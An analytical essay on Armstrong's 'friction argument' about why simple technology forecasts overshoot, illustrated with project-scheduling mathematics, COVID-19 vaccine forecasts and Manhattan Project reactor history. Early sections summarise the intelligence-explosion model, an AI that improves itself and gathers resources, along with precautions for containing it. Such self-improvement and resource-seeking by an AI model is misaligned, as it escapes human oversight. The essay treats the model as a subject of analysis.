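# The generalised friction argument: why simple forecasts of technological change tend to overshoot

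## What does the friction argument claim?

The generalised friction argument claims that forecasts of large technological change based on a simple model tend to overshoot, meaning that the change arrives later or turns out smaller than predicted. A simple model uses only a few stated causes or a single fitted curve. "Friction" is any factor outside the model that makes the outcome later or smaller than the model implies. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford who worked on the risks of artificial intelligence, named the argument in a 2013 blog post.

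Armstrong had in mind a particular forecast by the AI theorists Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They described an AI that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so quickly reaches great power, an acceleration usually called an intelligence explosion. The AI gathers resources along the way because they make almost any goal easier to reach. Armstrong compared this model to the supply and demand curves in economics textbooks, which are too simple to be strictly true but are roughly right, especially over long periods. He expected events to be messier than the model, but he was not trying to refute it.

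As premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. A simple model leaves out factors that bear on the outcome.
2. Those factors hinder the change more often than they help it.
3. So the change will probably come later, or in a weaker form, than the model implies.

The argument depends mostly on its claim that the factors models leave out tend to cause delay. Someone who accepts only that models leave things out should widen the range of dates in both directions without moving its middle. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster predicts a change in twenty years but ignores five independent factors, each of which moves the date by two years in either direction. If each factor is equally likely to hasten or delay the change, the average stays at twenty years and the change is as likely to come early as late, though it may now come anywhere between ten and thirty years. If each factor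 instead has a three in four chance of causing delay, the average moves to twenty-five years and the chance that the change comes later than forecast rises to about 90 per cent.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argued only that exposing a model's hidden assumptions generally increases uncertainty, because the model doesn't apply to futures in which an assumption turns out false. In the 2013 post, Armstrong also argued that simple forecasts tend to overshoot, for two reasons. People work against some changes, as armies do against a new weapon, and noise (the unmodelled details, whichever way they push) rarely improves a process and usually makes it worse.

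His own counterexample is the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists had a well-tested theory that gave them grounds to expect no surprises, and the simple forecast came true. He thought nobody had such grounds for AI, and that even after a thousand years of thinking about the problem, we would still need a caveat if we still expected noise.

Armstrong also gave three examples of forecasts that failed. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, but bombers were less successful in the air war that followed than he had feared. Science-fiction writers of 1960 expected space stations and Martian colonies, but expansion into space stalled after the Moon landings. Early AI researchers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on language or machine self-improvement in one summer, but the problems proved far harder. Armstrong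 said these were simply the examples that came to mind, and he acknowledged that there were unexpected successes too, often in economic policy. Examples gathered this way can illustrate the argument, but they don't show how often it holds.

### Late, weaker, or never

Calling a dramatic forecast a failure can mean that the event came late, that it came in a weaker or different form, or that it never came. Armstrong argues for lateness and a change of form. He says one can doubt the manner and timescale of an intelligence explosion without denying that it will happen. As an example, he argues that the old predictions about the bomber become accurate when applied to the intercontinental missile. One reader agreed in the comments, writing that friction is a reason to lengthen the timescale and look out for unexpected implementations, but that it does not obviously lower the overall probability.

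Armstrong's own reasoning implies that noise lowers the chance of an event as well as postponing it. He suggests that unexpected physics could only have made the chain reaction less likely to succeed, since random changes are more likely to break a feedback loop (a process whose output raises its own rate of growth) than to reinforce it. A broken loop might never produce the event, so if he is right, some of the probability has to go to "never". He may have thought the amount was small, but he doesn't give one.

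A different weakness of the change-of-form reading is its flexibility. The missile owes its importance to the nuclear warhead, and Baldwin's model contained neither. Allowing substitutions that large would make almost any forecast count as correct. Armstrong and colleagues recommend a practice that would help, which is to extract a falsifiable statement from a prediction before judging it. For a predicted "Omega point" in 2040, that means working out what would count as one. A forecaster who expects a weaker or different outcome should likewise say in advance how weak or different it can be and still count.

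Which precautions make sense depends on which of the three conclusions one draws. Armstrong mentions several precautions: surrounding an AI with a community of "uploads" (software copies of human minds that think as fast as it does), leaving the people of the time better equipped to contain a slowly growing AI, and building systems with deliberately limited influence on the world. He thought all of these would be a waste of effort against a fast and powerful explosion. Some become worth trying if a slower or weaker explosion is more likely than the simple model implies, but nobody would need them for this purpose if no explosion were coming.

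Armstrong also says that the argument is about our ability to predict AI, not about how difficult AI is. If a forecaster learns that some step towards AI needs ten times the computing power he had assumed, that is a fact about AI, and he should put it into the model and recalculate. Friction is whatever he still hasn't included. Oddly, this implies that a cautious forecast from a simple model should also be pushed back, since it leaves things out too. Armstrong mostly avoids this by discussing dramatic predictions, although his general statement covers all simple models.

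### Older versions of the idea

The term "friction" comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who used it in *On War*, a treatise he was working on in the 1820s, for whatever separates real war from war on paper. He asks the reader to imagine a traveller who, towards evening, has two stages left, an easy four or five leagues by post-horse on the high road. The traveller finds no horses, or bad ones, then hills and poor roads in the dark, and in the end is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodging. None of these obstacles is unusual. An army is more exposed to friction than a traveller because it consists of individuals, each with his own friction, and the least important man in a battalion can delay it. Rain can turn a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours.

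In the next chapter, online as Clausewitz Studies' *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz groups danger, bodily exertion, information and friction under the notion of "a general friction", which is nearly the same phrase Armstrong uses.

In all of Clausewitz's examples, friction makes things go worse than planned, but he doesn't prove that it must. Fog that stops a general from seeing the enemy also stops the enemy from seeing him, so one side's friction may be the other side's luck. Clausewitz says a general has to know about friction so that he can overcome it where possible and not expect a precision that it rules out. But he adds that the general most over-awed by friction is certainly not the best, a warning that could also apply to forecasters who discount every prediction.

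Armstrong cites the "first-step fallacy". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the name in the 1960s for a mistake he saw behind the optimism of AI researchers, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took it up. The mistake is to predict ultimate success from limited early success, when climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. This is narrower than the friction argument because it applies only to people who extrapolate from a promising start. It also implies that the goal may never be reached, whereas the friction argument predicts a delay.

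Dreyfus came close to drawing that conclusion about AI. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he described a recurring pattern of early successes leading to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think he was right about much of this, and for the right reasons. But he treated the delays as evidence of a barrier, suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that nobody could at that time do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. Armstrong and colleagues think he took these predictions too far, and point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and translate most passages to an understandable level.

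The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a joke on the same subject in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's law says that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. His example was computer chess, where people used to say a champion program was ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. The law is plausible as a remark about people who know they are optimistic and correct for it, but not by enough. Taken literally, it would mean that every allowance was too small and no job ever finished, but the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

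### How Amara's law differs

Amara's law is easy to mistake for the friction argument because half of it makes the same claim. Roy Amara, once president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, held that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found it unclear when or in what context Amara said it, and reports that colleagues place it somewhere in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was circulating by 1965, when J.C.R. Licklider repeated a "modern maxim" in a book on the future of libraries that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

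*Amara's Law*, a 2026 Digitopoly essay on the economics of the saying, attributes the short-run error to small frictions like those Clausewitz described. A new product has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the resistance of people who already have a routine. MP3 compression solved the engineering problem of moving music across a network, but copyright law, record labels' incentives and the lack of a workable way to pay still stood in the way. The commercial system therefore took years to reorganise, which the essay describes as a delay rather than a failure.

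The long-run error arises because separate decisions accumulate. Over two decades, decisions about licensing, phones, subscriptions and streaming added up to a new way of producing, distributing and paying for music, and nobody had designed it at the outset. The essayist thinks technologists make both errors because they look at the technology and neglect the economic system it is about to enter.

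If that is right, the same neglected system slows a technology at first and amplifies it later, so the claim that omitted factors mostly hinder would hold for a while and then reverse. Armstrong's comparison with supply and demand allows the simple model to be roughly right in the end, whereas under Amara's law the eventual effect exceeds the forecast. A forecaster who reduced a two-year forecast and a thirty-year forecast by the same proportion would therefore be following Armstrong's argument but not Amara's law.

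It is hard to judge how much trouble this causes. Digitopoly's cases, among them digital music and the commercial internet, are selected examples of technologies that prospered, so they can't show how often the large long-run effect arrives. Neither Amara nor the essayist says when overestimating gives way to underestimating. Amara was talking about the effects of a technology once it exists, while Armstrong's argument also covers whether and when anyone gets it to work.

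### What is possible and what people choose to build

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that he had conflated two kinds of forecast. The commenter argued that forecasts of what technology would make possible had done well, because we could have had cities on the Moon before 2000 if we had wanted them, and that the forecasts that failed were about policy. On this view, technology usually improves steadily, whereas human decisions are chaotic. An essayist on Slate Star Codex Abridged similarly complains that in futurology people predict that fifty years of hard work will produce a lunar colony, then look for someone to blame when hardly anyone has done the work.

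The chance that a thing exists by a given date is the chance that it is possible by then, multiplied by the chance that people choose to build it if they can. Suppose a lunar city had a 90 per cent chance of being possible by 2000, and people had a 20 per cent chance of choosing to build one if they could. The chance of seeing one was then 18 per cent. The absence of a city in 2000 is therefore weak evidence that the engineers were wrong about what was possible. An observer who knows nothing else should lower the estimate that a city was possible only from 90 per cent to about 88.

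Armstrong's post already contained a reply of sorts. The space forecasts depended on continued investment, and he said changes in government investment were practically certain. Politics was therefore another friction missing from the model behind any forecast that colonies would exist by some date. He and the commenter can both be right, because they are assessing different claims. Armstrong and colleagues classify a claim that AI or a colony will exist by a certain year as a timeline, and a claim that a given method will succeed if someone carries it out as a plan. A decision not to build makes the timeline false but does not test the plan.

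The commenter goes too far with the word "untested". Nobody has tried to build a city on the Moon, so nobody has run into the delays and unpleasant discoveries that building one would involve. The claim that we could have done it by 2000 is itself a forecast from a simple model.

The commenter applied the same distinction to AI. Nothing known about computing rules out an intelligence explosion, the commenter wrote, but whether anyone builds a system capable of one depends on policy, and governments might agree to ban AI above a certain level. The commenter considered it futile to predict policy, and so advised assuming the worst and planning for it. That may be a sensible way to prepare, but as a forecast it ignores the chance that people choose not to build such a system, which is the same mistake the commenter had accused the space enthusiasts of making.

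## Why would unforeseen factors cause delay more often than speed?

The friction argument needs a reason why the factors a model leaves out should hinder progress more often than they help. Armstrong's reason was that noise usually makes a process worse, but that comes close to restating the premise. A better reason is that a project with several parts can finish late on average even if good surprises are as common as bad ones. This depends on how the parts combine, and some combinations can make the project finish early on average instead.

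### Steps that follow one another

A step in a project can't take less than zero time, but there is no limit to how long it can take. Suppose a step is as likely to take more than a month as less, and its duration is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. One time in twenty, the step takes less than about eight days, finishing at least three weeks ahead of the one-month median. One time in twenty, it takes more than 3.7 months, a delay of at least 2.7 months. The long delays raise the average duration to 1.38 months.

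Ten of these steps in a row therefore take 13.8 months on average. A planner who adds up the ten medians will forecast ten months, and if the steps are independent, he has only about a one in six chance of finishing by then. Adding up the most likely durations would give an even worse forecast. Durations in this distribution cluster at the short end and spread out at the long end, so the most likely duration is only about 0.53 months, and ten of those total a little over five months.

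However, the planner would have been right on average if he had used means, because his ten figures would have added up to 13.8 months. This holds whether or not the steps are independent, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The project would finish early slightly more often than late, and an occasional very late finish would balance the early ones. So skewed durations produce an overshoot only among forecasters who think in terms of typical durations and neglect the long tail. Many people probably do think that way when asked how long a job takes, but the overshoot then depends on how people estimate as well as on the skew. This habit is separate from the planning fallacy, in which people are also too optimistic about the typical case.

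The size of the error depends on how uncertain the steps are. With a spread of 0.1, the mean is only half a per cent above the median, so a builder putting up his fiftieth identical house can ignore the difference. With a spread of 1.5, the mean is about three times the median. Research is more like the second case, since some of its steps may never have been tried before.

Whether the steps vary independently also affects the odds of finishing late, but not the average duration. Suppose whatever stretches one step stretches all ten in the same proportion. The project then takes ten times as long as any one step, so its median is ten months, and the planner who promised ten months is late exactly half the time. The average is still 13.8 months, because the bad cases are now much worse.

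### Parts that must all be ready

A forecaster who uses the mean time for each part will still underestimate how long the whole takes if the parts proceed side by side and the whole has to wait for the last one. For example, a forecaster might expect a technology in twenty years when it has five independent parts, each equally likely to be ready after eighteen years or after twenty-two. The forecaster is right that each part takes twenty years on average. But one late part delays the technology even if the other four are early. The technology therefore arrives early only one time in 32, and its average arrival is after 21.9 years.

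The same thing happens to the odds of meeting a deadline. If a project has five independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is 33 per cent. If the parts all depend on one supplier, so that they are either all on time or all late, the chance stays at 80 per cent. Most real projects fall between these two cases.

Long tails make the delay larger. Suppose the time needed for each of the five parts has an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. This means that an unfinished part has the same chance of being finished in the next week, however long people have already worked on it. If work on all five starts together, the first is ready after a fifth of a year on average. The next takes another quarter of a year, then a third, then a half, and the last takes another year. The average total is 2.28 years, even though each part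 takes only one year on average.

Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, gives the example of a milestone that depends on an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, the milestone has a 36 per cent chance, and a third test with the same odds reduces that to 22 per cent. The guidance also describes a February 2011 schedule for a Coast Guard cutter, in which the delivery milestone depended on 57 converging activities and was already five days behind. If 57 independent activities are each 99 per cent likely to finish on time, the milestone has a 56 per cent chance of being met, and if each is 95 per cent likely, the chance is about 5 per cent. The cutter's activities presumably shared some causes of delay, which would have improved the odds, but neither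 the Coast Guard nor the shipbuilder had done a risk analysis because the contract didn't require one.

Researchers studied merge bias most closely in PERT, a planning method that the US Navy developed in the late 1950s and used on the Polaris missile. A planner using PERT replaces each activity with its expected duration, then estimates the project's duration as the length of the longest path through the network of activities. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, pointed out that this estimate is always optimistic, even though every number in it is a mean. He simulated projects with parallel paths, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, running each project 10,000 times. Projects with one path took 10.00 on average, those with two took 10.55, those with five took 11.24 and those with ten took 11.65. A second path had to be nearly as long as the first to make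 much difference. When he paired a path of mean 10 with one of mean 8, the average rose only to 10.04.

The direction of the bias is therefore certain, but its size isn't. For a more realistic network from an Air Force handbook, PERT gave Van Slyke an estimate of 66 and his simulation gave 67, a negligible difference. When he assumed that any duration between each activity's best and worst case was equally likely, PERT gave 72 and the simulation 77.6. K. R. MacCrimmon and C. A. Ryavec also tried to measure the errors in PERT, in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). They found that the estimate for a single activity could be wrong by 33 per cent in extreme cases, but by at most 5 or 10 per cent in realistic ones, according to Sullivan and Hayya's *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978). For a whole network, Sullivan and Hayya cite an example with an optimistic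 bias of 172 per cent, which presumably means that the project would take 2.7 times as long as estimated.

Large errors occur only under particular conditions. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project whose manager would have thought his chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The paper traces such errors to several parallel paths with similar mean durations and large variances. A new technology is likely to have large variances, but a forecaster often can't know whether it also has many parts of similar difficulty, because nobody has drawn the project network yet.

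### Parts that stay slow

A project can also disappoint without bad luck, because one part stays slow while the others speed up. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a new tool makes 90 of those hours ten times faster. The job now takes 9 hours plus the remaining 10, or 19 in total, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if the tool did its share instantly, the other 10 hours would remain, so the job can never become more than ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If the improved part took a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

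A forecaster who knows about the slow 10 hours can include them and get the right answer. Amdahl's law leads to an overshoot only when the forecaster measures progress on the part that is improving and assumes that the whole will speed up equally. That mistake is easy to make because the part that has just become ten times faster gets the most attention.

The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with faster computers take on bigger problems. Someone with the new tool could still work for 100 hours, spending 10 on the slow part and 90 on the fast part, and finish fast work that used to take 900 hours. That is 9.1 times the old amount of work, as long as the slow part doesn't grow with the job. A bottleneck therefore matters more to a forecast of when people will finish a fixed task than to a forecast of how much they will get done.

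Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output as the result of many tasks that complement each other, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and they set it below one. If it is exactly one half, and all tasks count equally, the formula for total output *Y* is simple:

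1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃ + …

where *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. If there are ten equal tasks and nine of these amounts rise tenfold, total output rises 5.3 times, exactly as in Amdahl's example. If the nine become infinite, output rises only tenfold, because it can't exceed the amount of the tenth task. Firms can move people from the nine tasks to the tenth, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. With an elasticity above one, the tasks would be substitutes, and an unlimited supply of any one of them would make total output unlimited as well.

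Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much bottlenecks have mattered in the past. They imagine that American private business had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, while the machines it already used went on improving at their actual pace. They calculate that 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The figure is preliminary and relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the figure is even roughly right, most growth came from removing bottlenecks, which took decades, and little came from speeding up work that machines already did.

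Bottlenecks are a reason to expect delay rather than permanent failure. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. People disagree about how much bottlenecks matter, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this disagreement largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than the people building it do.

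### When any one route is enough

Jones and Tonetti's model also includes the opposite case. A farm has to both till the soil and plant the seed, but it needs only one way of tilling. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor. At each stage they could use the cheapest method available, so a poor method did no harm if a better one existed.

The same is true of time. Suppose an invention has five independent routes, each of which would take ten years on average and has a constant chance of success from month to month. If people pursue all five from the start, the first success comes after two years on average. A forecaster who looked at any one route, or averaged all five, would predict ten years, which is much too late. When any one of several routes is enough, surprises that are good as often as they are bad bring the date forward. If each of the five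 routes is instead equally likely to take eighteen years or twenty-two, the invention arrives after eighteen years 31 times out of 32, because only one route has to go well.

The fall from ten years to two depends on some generous assumptions:

- **The routes must differ a good deal in how long they take.** If each takes somewhere between eight and twelve years, with every duration in that range equally likely, the first success comes after about 8.7 years.
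- **They must not share an obstacle.** Five designs that all need the same missing material are in effect one route.
- **They must not compete for the same money.** If five teams share a budget that would have paid for one, and each works at a fifth of the speed, the first success takes ten years on average, so spreading the money has gained nothing.

Most technologies combine the two structures, since they need several parts and each part can be made in several ways. The table gives the average time for some combinations, assuming that each effort is independent, has a constant chance of success and takes ten years on average.

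| What the outcome needs | Average time |
|---|---|
| One part, one route | 10 years |
| Five parts one after another, one route each | 50 years |
| Five parts side by side, one route each | 22.8 years |
| One part, any of five routes | 2 years |
| Five parts side by side, any of five routes to each | 4.6 years |

Whether surprises make a forecast too fast or too slow therefore depends on whether the outcome needs all of several parts or only one of several routes, and on which of these the forecaster has overlooked. Forecasters tend to overshoot when they miss a part and undershoot when they miss a route. Armstrong's premise that omitted factors mostly hinder is true when forecasters mostly miss parts.

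There is some reason to think that unforeseen factors cause delay more often than speed. A plan usually describes one route, and people discover its missing parts only when they try to carry it out. But a person absorbed in one plan may also know very little about what rivals are trying. Arithmetic alone can't settle whether people more often overlook the missing parts of a plan or the progress of rivals.

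A broad forecast that somebody will find a way to do something is likely to come true sooner than a forecast that a particular design will work, because it needs only one approach to succeed rather than every part of one design. Baldwin's claim about the bomber was wrong as he stated it, but the broader claim that some weapon would get past every defence could come true in several ways, including through the missile.

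Jones also thinks weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because a bad actor can do great damage by breaking a single link. For example, a financial system works only if nearly all of its parts do, so an attacker needs only one weakness to disrupt it. A forecaster could therefore overshoot on a technology's benefits and undershoot on its dangers.

### A test on the COVID-19 vaccine

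The search for a COVID-19 vaccine is a fair test because there were many possible routes to a vaccine and experts recorded their forecasts in advance. Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine experts between 23 June and 5 July 2020 for *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022). The median expert expected a vaccine to be available to the general public in the United States or Canada in September or October 2021, and gave the first large trial a 40 per cent chance of failing to show that its vaccine worked.

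The outcome needed only one candidate to succeed, which was far more likely than all of them succeeding. At the time of the survey, three candidates had reached Phase 3, the last stage of testing before approval, with eight more in Phase 2 and eleven in Phase 1. If each of the three leaders had an independent 40 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail was about 6 per cent. The true figure was higher, since vaccines against the same virus can fail for the same reasons, but the candidates in earlier phases improved the odds that at least one would succeed. By 12 November 2020, there were 48 candidates in clinical trials and 164 in earlier stages, according to the World Health Organization count cited in *COVID-19 Anti-Vaccine Sentiments*.

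Two of the routes stalled that autumn. According to the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*, AstraZeneca halted its Phase 3 trial on 8 September and Johnson & Johnson halted its own on 12 October. Either halt would have delayed a project that needed both vaccines. But on 9 November, Pfizer announced that its vaccine was 90 per cent effective in preliminary results. Its large trial had begun only in late July, so it wasn't among the three leaders when the experts answered the survey.

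Every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021, about five months before the experts' median date. The experts had been too pessimistic, as the many possible routes to a vaccine would suggest. Other doctors were more pessimistic still. *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, found that 23 per cent of physicians expected there would never be a useful vaccine.

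The test is weaker than it looks, however. The experts knew that there were many candidates, and the question was about any vaccine, so they could have allowed for the number of routes. They may have done so correctly and been wrong about something else, such as how fast a single trial could go. Governments were also paying for several candidates at once, so the routes weren't competing for one fixed budget as they might in an ordinary year. The United States put $472 million into Moderna's vaccine in July alone. And once a vaccine had worked, the remaining steps all had to succeed, since people could get a dose only after regulators had approved it, factories had made enough of it and clinics had received it. Those steps took more than five months, compared with about four between the experts' survey and Pfizer's result.

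## Do surprises break feedback loops or strengthen them?

Armstrong thought random changes were more likely to break a feedback loop than to reinforce it, because the output of each round becomes the input of the next. A surprise that slightly reduces the output of every round can therefore stop the growth. The teams developing COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, worked separately, so a halted trial at one company didn't slow the others.

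Armstrong supported the claim with a thought experiment. Before the first nuclear chain reaction, an alien announces that our theory of fission is very wrong and that completely new phenomena occur at these energies. Armstrong felt that this news could only make a chain reaction less likely. If the problem were very sloppy experimental work instead of a bad theory, he thought we could be nearly certain that no chain reaction would happen.

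### Why a loop near its threshold is fragile

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Over a thousand generations, the number grows by a factor of about 21,000 if *k* is 1.01, and falls to about one neutron for every 23,000 at the start if *k* is 0.99.

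Losing two neutrons in every hundred is therefore enough to make an explosively growing reaction die out. An account at the Nuclear Museum puts the smallest useful excess over 1 at about 0.001, although a reaction would achieve little at that rate. Builders also have to allow for every material that absorbs neutrons without splitting.

Suppose physicists expect a *k* of 1.01. A surprise that lowers *k* by 0.02 stops the reaction, while one that raises it by 0.02 only makes the reaction grow faster. So only the bad surprise changes whether the loop runs at all. This seems to be what Armstrong had in mind.

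But the asymmetry comes from starting above the threshold. If physicists expect a *k* of 0.99, only a surprise that raises *k* can change the answer. Suppose their best estimate is 1.02, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.005. They can be practically certain that the reaction will run. If the alien persuades them that the standard deviation is really 0.05, the chance falls to 66 per cent. If their estimate is 0.98, the same change raises the chance from almost nothing to 34 per cent. In both cases, the greater uncertainty moves the probability towards a half.

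Armstrong's intuition is right for someone who was already nearly sure of success, since that person's confidence can only fall. But he also says that experts had been far too willing to rule out a chain reaction in advance, and the alien's news should have made them more hopeful. Fission was itself a new phenomenon, which chemists discovered in 1938, and it made the feedback loop possible.

The probability would fall below a half only if the errors were biased towards failure. There is some reason to think they are in a nuclear reactor. Nearly all the neutrons come from the splitting of uranium, but they can be absorbed by the graphite, the cooling water, the metal tubes or an impurity, or escape through the surface. So a substance that nobody has considered is more likely to absorb neutrons than to supply them.

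The sloppy experiment supports Armstrong better than the alien does, because a random change to something already well arranged usually makes it worse. Physicists arrange the uranium and graphite to waste as few neutrons as possible, so most careless departures from their design will waste more. Armstrong made a similar point in the comments on his post, where he said that random changes to the earth's ecosystem might open up great opportunities but would more probably leave us worse off.

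However, the alien doesn't change how the uranium behaves. Only our beliefs about it are wrong. Those wrong beliefs can still make disappointment more likely if people used them to choose the design. Suppose ten designs all have a true *k* of exactly 1, and physicists estimate each with a standard error of 0.02. The design with the highest estimate will have an estimated *k* of about 1.03, so whoever builds it will get a lower *k* than they expected. This bias arises only when there are several designs to choose from and the estimates are poor.

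### What the physicists knew in 1942

Enrico Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, in a stack of graphite and uranium. Armstrong treats this as an exception to his own rule. He uses the term "anti-noise theory" for the well-tested theory that gave physicists grounds to expect no surprises.

The pile worked as he had predicted, and the only surprise was a pleasant one. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, the team had planned to build a sphere, but the pile reached the critical point somewhat sooner than they expected, so they left the top flattened. They had only six tons of uranium metal and used 34 tons of uranium oxide for the rest, which makes the early success more impressive.

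An anti-noise theory covers only the conditions in which people have tested it. The Chicago pile ran at half a watt, and briefly at 200 watts. The Manhattan Project's planned reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were to run at 250 megawatts, 500 million times half a watt. An intermediate reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was initially designed to produce one megawatt. The physicists had excellent reasons to expect a chain reaction at Hanford, but much weaker reasons to expect no surprises at full power.

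### Xenon at Hanford

Operators began loading uranium into the first Hanford reactor, the B reactor, on 13 September 1944. They started production at very low power late on 26 September and raised the power to nine megawatts at 1.40 the next morning. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the reactor ran without incident until about three o'clock, at a higher power than any previous chain reaction. Then it began to lose reactivity, the margin by which *k* can exceed 1, and eventually shut down.

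The cause was xenon-135, which absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction could not continue. When uranium splits, some of the fragments decay into iodine and then, over several hours, into xenon, so the xenon built up only after the operators had raised the power. Xenon-135 has a half-life of a little over nine hours, so after a shutdown it gradually decayed and the reactor could start again.

Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus captures neutrons. According to the Nuclear Museum, the largest known value was about 50,000 barns before physicists found that xenon-135 had a value of about 3.5 million. In its official history, the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the Manhattan Project, likewise put xenon-135's value at about 70 times the previous record.

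Spare capacity rescued the reactor. Theory indicated that 1,500 fuel tubes would be enough, but the builders had installed 2,004. As the operators filled more of them, the extra uranium supplied enough neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. The Manhattan District gives the power at each stage:

| Tubes filled with uranium | Power in megawatts |
|---|---|
| 1,003 | 17 |
| 1,128 | 30 |
| 1,300 | 60 |
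| 1,500 | 90 |
| 2,004 | 250 |

With only the 1,500 tubes that theory called for, the reactor would have reached little more than a third of its intended power, at least at first. Because plutonium output depends on power and running time, making a given amount would have taken nearly three times as long. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up* includes a letter saying that the reactor would have been inoperable if xenon poisoning had remained dominant up to the full capacity of the core. But the figures for 1,500 tubes suggest that xenon would have slowed the forecast plutonium production without preventing it.

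The B reactor reached full power on 4 February 1945, just over four months after it started. Xenon caused only part of that delay. The operators held the reactor at 90 megawatts for most of November to collect data, and they put off filling the last 500 tubes until they had tested the safety rods on the second reactor. The second reactor took eight weeks to reach full power and the third took eleven days. The surprise had threatened the whole programme, but it caused very little delay once people understood it.

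Accounts differ on how much of a surprise the effect was. The Nuclear Museum's account calls its size "completely unheard of, and unpredicted", but adds that the physicist John Wheeler had worried about fission products stopping the reaction. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), a technical report from the site, says that the designers expected strongly absorbing fission products and provided extra reactivity for them, but did not know which isotope would cause the trouble. Other accounts credit the extra reactivity to engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant. The letter in Physics Today attributes the extra third to normal practice in chemical engineering. Atomic Archive reports that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont says the extra reactivity "was the thing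 that saved us".

Either way, people allowed for a friction they couldn't identify, as Armstrong recommends, but they did it by adding fuel tubes instead of lowering the forecast. The extra third was partly lucky, since nobody had calculated it from the properties of xenon. But the Manhattan District argues that luck played a limited part, because if xenon-135 had absorbed neutrons even more strongly, the physicists would probably have noticed it in the earlier experimental reactors and could have designed for it. Small-scale testing probably limited the size of any remaining surprise, though it didn't rule one out.

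The builders also needed a margin against too much reactivity. During normal running, the xenon absorbed spare neutrons, which reduced the reactor's power and made it safer than expected. But once the xenon was gone after a shutdown, the reactor had far more spare neutrons than anyone had planned for, and its power could rise dangerously fast at a restart. The builders had installed nine control rods where theory called for about three, and the extra rods were essential for holding the power down.

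### Lithium at Castle Bravo

Ten years later, a feedback loop turned out stronger than its designers had calculated. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that its scientists had predicted a yield of six to seven megatons and got 15. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the best guess before the test as six megatons, with a range of four to eight. The actual yield was two and a half times that best guess and nearly double the top of the range.

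The bomb used a new solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Neutrons turn lithium into tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, the form that the designers expected to take part in this process. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains that neutrons also converted lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than its designers had expected.

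This was close to the alien's scenario, with new phenomena at energies where the theory was incomplete. The new phenomena made the reaction stronger, although Armstrong felt that learning of such phenomena could only count against a chain reaction. His general conclusion also covers how large an effect will be, which the bomb's designers badly underestimated. The example arguably doesn't test his narrower question of whether a loop would run, because nobody doubted that the bomb would go off.

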